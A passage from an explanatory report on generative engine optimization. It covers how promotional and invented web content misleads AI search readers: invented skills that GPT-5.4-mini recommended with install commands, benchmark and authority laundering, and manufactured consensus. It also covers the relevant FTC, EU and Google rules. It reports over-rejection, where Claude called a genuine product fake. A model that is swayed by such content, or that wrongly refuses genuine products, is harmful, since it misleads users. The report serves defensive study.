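In all ten attacked cases, GPT-5.4-mini also gave the exact command for installing the invented skill, so a user who followed the advice would have run software from an unknown source.

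If a useful answer counts as correct in the clean version and a refusal counts as correct in the attacked one, each model scores 10 out of 20, the same as a program that always refuses or always accepts. Neither model separated genuine skills from invented ones on these questions.

GPT-5.4-mini's 17 out of 18 comes from a second set of questions, which covered skills for OpenClaw, Anthropic's own products and another program called Hermes Agent. Claude's 8 out of 10 comes from the first set, so the two results are not directly comparable. With only ten questions, Claude's true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

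Further trials suggest that Claude's caution depended on what the skill would do. Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the questions so that the skill would only read information, for example summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude's rejections of OpenClaw fell from 80% to zero, though it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. It made no such rejections in three clean questions about Hermes Agent or eight about ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

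Some of this caution is reasonable, because a program that can spend someone's money deserves scrutiny. But telling a user that a real product is fake is a factual error. Step 6 can catch it if the AI reader looks for evidence against its own suspicions as well as against the promoter's claims. Rejecting too much can also help a promoter. Chen and colleagues note that if invented brands fill a category and a model responds by distrusting the whole category, it also turns people away from the genuine products in it.

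Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero in the main SearchGEO test, but a model that never recommended anything would also score zero, so this result can't show whether the model wrongly rejects genuine content. An evaluation of an AI reader needs clean and attacked versions of the same questions, with separate rates for how often the reader accepts false content and how often it rejects genuine content.

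## Rules on misleading promotion and text written for AI readers

A regulator can ask Norvane's maker for the three tests that Norvane lost, which an AI reader can't find. Advertising law in the United States and the European Union already covers true statements that mislead. Lawmakers had human readers in mind, though, so it is less clear how the law applies when an AI reads the advertisement and the buyer sees only a summary.

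### When a true sentence breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it finds deception when three conditions hold:

1. A claim, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

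The FTC judges an advertisement by the *net impression* of the whole, not sentence by sentence. For example, an old label for the mouthwash Listerine put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this placement implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Norvane's website similarly puts the rival's failure in March next to the two hospitals' move in April.

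An omission is deceptive if buyers need the missing information to avoid being misled, even when every statement is literally true. But the FTC does not require sellers to disclose everything that would help a buyer. Norvane's case would therefore depend on whether reasonable buyers take one restore test as representative, and the FTC might want evidence of that, such as a survey. Under its statement, the FTC also considers whether buyers could get the omitted information elsewhere, which they could not for the three lost tests.

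The FTC separately requires *substantiation*. An advertisement that makes an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so the FTC treats a claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive. A made-up figure would clearly fail. "41.7% less restore time" is harder to judge because the maker did measure something, and the question would be whether six machines and one win in four tests are a reasonable basis.

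European law is more explicit. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005), a practice can be misleading about the results or material features of product tests, among other subjects, "even if the information is factually correct". Omitting material information that the average consumer needs is also misleading. Authorities can act without proving intent or negligence, so it would not matter whether Norvane's marketing department was dishonest or careless.

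Courts and authorities in the EU can also require a seller to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. This could reveal more than any provenance check, but only if the regulator asks for proof of the implied claim that Norvane is generally faster. If it asks only about the published sentence, the maker can hand over the report of the test Norvane won and leave out the other three.

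The directive would not help the hospital that asked about backup products, because it protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Businesses must rely on separate EU rules for advertising to traders, which allow a comparison with a competitor only if it objectively compares features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. One win in four tests is hard to defend as representative. The FTC instead judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as a drug advertisement for doctors, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

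### Paid articles and fake reviews

The FTC (2016) counts an advertisement's format toward its net impression, so a paid article that looks like news can mislead through its layout. The EU directive bans paid editorial content outright if the content does not make the payment clear. It also bans false claims of endorsement and posing as a consumer.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by a company's own managers, and fake followers or views. It also bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The FTC can seek up to $51,744 per violation, according to *Final Rule Announced*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Dissecting the New FTC Final Rule That Regulates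 Fake Reviews and More*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, contrasts the rule with the FTC's Endorsement Guides. The guides deal with people who receive money or other incentives to endorse a product, while the rule applies directly to companies that use reviews in their advertising.

The rule probably does not cover most lists in which a company ranks itself first. If the list is on the company's own site, under its own name, the company is not clearly passing it off as independent. But a buyer who reads the ranking in an AI answer may not be able to see whose list it is.

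| Attack family | US rules | EU rules | What probably stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | Misleading omissions | Misleading omissions, and true statements that deceive | Missing facts that are useful but not needed to correct a false impression |
| Unsupported precision | Reasonable basis for objective claims | Proof of factual claims on demand | Invented statistics on a page that promotes no product |
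| Benchmark laundering | Net impression and reasonable basis | Misleading presentation of test results | An unconnected site that copies the score without its conditions |
| Authority laundering | Disguised advertisements, and controlled review sites posing as independent | Undisclosed paid articles and false endorsements | A clear label that the AI reader drops |
| Manufactured consensus | Fake, bought and insider reviews | Fake reviews and endorsements | Ordinary reprints, and many rewrites of one accurate press release |
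| Circular citation | Reasonable basis, for the seller's own claim | Proof of factual claims, for the seller's own claim | Loops that form among unconnected sites |

The last column contains many cases in which nobody has behaved badly, such as a newspaper that reprints an agency story.

### A page that only a machine has read

The EU directive defines a consumer as a natural person, and the FTC's rule refers to "ordinary consumers". An AI reader is neither, so a legal case would have to be about the person who received the AI's answer.

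The FTC asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, not whether it misled anyone. It could therefore still judge a page like Norvane's, which anyone can visit, by what a reasonable human visitor would conclude. Cases are harder when a person and an AI reader would form different impressions of the same page.

One such case is a label that people can see but the AI reader leaves out. Suppose a newspaper clearly marks an article about Norvane as sponsored, and a search agent passes on the claim without the label. The newspaper has complied with the law, yet the buyer receives an unlabeled advertisement. The FTC's principles suggest an argument against the advertiser. Accurate text further down an advertisement may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. An advertiser who knows that AI tools routinely drop a label could be in a similar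 position. The 2024 rule also requires disclosures about insiders to be clear in each medium in which people receive them, which might include an AI answer. But it would be harsh to hold advertisers responsible for every AI summary of their pages, since they do not control how a model writes it.

A page can also mislead a model without misleading a person. Someone who sees the same press release on five sites may recognize it, while some models treat it as five confirmations. The FTC does not hold advertisers responsible for unreasonable misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and a publisher could argue that the model's inference is equally unreasonable. However, the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the advertiser intended it. A generative engine optimization (GEO) agency that kept rewriting a page until test models recommended the product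 would have a record of what it intended.

The FTC considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. AI models differ widely in how easily the same pages mislead them, so whether a page is "likely to mislead" could depend on which assistants people use and when someone tests them. These arguments extend rules written for human readers to AI readers, and a court might not accept them.

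### Who answers for the recommendation

The company that sells the product is the easiest to hold responsible, because the claim is its own, but a GEO agency can be responsible too. The EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, and the ban on false reviews covers both submitting and commissioning them. Under the US rule, a business that writes or sells a fake review breaks the law itself, and the company that buys the review is liable if it knew or should have known the review was fake. The agency's liability doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine reads the review first.

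Some promoters attack a rival instead of praising their own product. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, the head of a search agency describes how competitors could fund forum posts, comparison pages and sponsored articles that make another brand look worse. The US provision on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business or products. But a separate provision prohibits paying for reviews with a particular sentiment, positive or negative, whichever business or product they are about.

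The law is less settled for AI providers. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' answers. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC holds that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company may deceive them if it deliberately configures its system to pursue another goal without prominently disclosing this. The proposal mainly concerns ideological goals and state laws such as Colorado's AI act, but its reasoning also seems to apply to a provider that secretly took money to recommend Norvane. The EU directive already bans undisclosed paid placement in search results.

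In most GEO, however, the seller pays an agency and the AI provider receives nothing. If the model then recommends Norvane because it misjudged the evidence, that is an ordinary error. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the proposal does not target wrong answers caused by technical limitations. Honest mistakes may be hard to tell from deliberate ones in practice, since the FTC has no test that separates them, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC had not said when it might adopt a final version.

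A provider could still be responsible for what it promises. *Caught in the Middle* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets the proposal as treating an AI system's implied promise of accuracy as a claim made to consumers. If so, a company that advertised reliable shopping advice would need a reasonable basis for that claim, and tests of how easily promotional pages mislead its product would be relevant evidence. Without such a promise, the buyer may have no one to hold responsible for the recommendation itself, because the seller did not write it and the provider made a mistake without meaning to steer anyone.

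### Google's spam policy

Platforms can act faster than regulators, and they don't need to show that anyone was deceived. Google's spam policy already covered techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking content highly. On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

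Under this definition, Google lists practices familiar from ordinary search, such as generating many pages of little value, copying content from other sites without adding anything, hiding text from human visitors and buying links to raise a page's rank. Google finds violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and its owner can ask Google to reconsider.

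The rules cover some methods of manufacturing consensus, such as running several sites to hide the scale of an operation, but they apply much less to selective omission. Norvane's sentence on its maker's website breaks none of them, because Google's policy covers how a page gains prominence, not what readers will infer from it.

Google's *site reputation policy* is the closest thing to a rule against authority laundering. It applies when a trusted site hosts somebody else's content mainly to benefit from the host's standing in search. Google's reviewers do something like a provenance check, looking at whether the page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who claims authorship, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article about CBD oils that has no named author or commercial label and copies a marketplace's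 text. Google would probably take action against it. But Google's list of acceptable uses includes press release services, syndicated news, and advertorials meant for the publication's own readers.

Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 its penalties under this policy would no longer affect results shown in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead rank the hosted section separately from the rest of the site. The change followed an investigation under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large technology companies. A European Commission spokesman said the old policy "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. Google had warned that applying the act too broadly could prevent it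 from protecting its search results. Both concerns are reasonable, since publishers earn money from commercial partners and some partners pay mainly for the publisher's name.

The effect of the May change is hard to separate from what Google was already doing. For example, Google had dropped nearly all of StateGlobe's invented statistics before May. ChatGPT, which Google's policy does not cover, was still citing them in October. John Mueller implied that Google's own enforcement was also still incomplete that month.

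### Proposals for governing GEO

In a June 2026 position paper, Wen and colleagues argue that rules for individual pages are not enough, because the user sees only the finished answer. They want AI providers to label answers whose sources have a commercial connection, and policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to such answers. The label would appear only when the answer relied on a source with a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link, a "sponsored" tag in the page's code or structured funding data. They also propose a panel that explains why the system chose its evidence, and a way for users to see alternative evidence.

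Wen and colleagues acknowledge that labels will sometimes be wrong and can reduce trust in accurate content. They reply that this is a reason to use narrow triggers and test the wording, not to leave commercial influence hidden. A more serious problem is that the clearest signals come from publishers who disclose, so an honest advertiser who tags a paid link would get the label while one who hides the payment would not. Wen and colleagues warn that hidden promotion can already outperform open advertising, and this kind of label could increase that advantage. They also propose that platforms downrank covert promoters, but this would offset the effect only if platforms could find them. Norvane's page would probably get no label, since a maker has no sponsor on its own website. A note saying "this source sells the product" would be more useful there and easier to apply.

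The paper's other main proposal is regular outside audits. Auditors would ask several AI products a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording the answers and citations. These audits could show whether a change such as Google's had any effect. Wen and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $50 to $300, although their cost table reaches $975 for 30,000 queries with GPT-5.4.

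A small experiment in the paper shows why auditors would need many versions of each question. Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning and compared the websites that each model cited. The set of cited sites changed for all 30 questions with each of three Gemini models, for 25 with GPT-5.4 and for four with GPT-4o. The researchers did not report how much the citations change when someone asks the same question twice, so some of these changes might have occurred without rewording.

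People who work in GEO argue that most of it is ordinary publishing. The practitioners Digiday interviewed recommend keeping product information accurate and consistent, and publishing specifications and user guides. One research company estimates that product and service guides account for up to 28% of citations in AI search. Charlie Terry, who runs a marketing agency, says that manipulating what AI tools say about an established brand is much harder than people assume, and that the brands with the strongest reputations do best. Terry's agency benefits if clients believe this, but the live experiments partly support it. In those experiments, AI products seldom repeated the invented claims about the fictional keyboard.

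Wen and colleagues distinguish benign from malicious GEO by whether the content stays truthful and verifiable. That distinction doesn't fit Norvane's sentence well, because the sentence misleads even though it is true and an outsider could in principle repeat the test. A definition based on net impression would handle it better. A ban on writing for AI readers would be worse than either definition, because it would also apply to a maker that published all four test results in a form that a model could easily find and quote.
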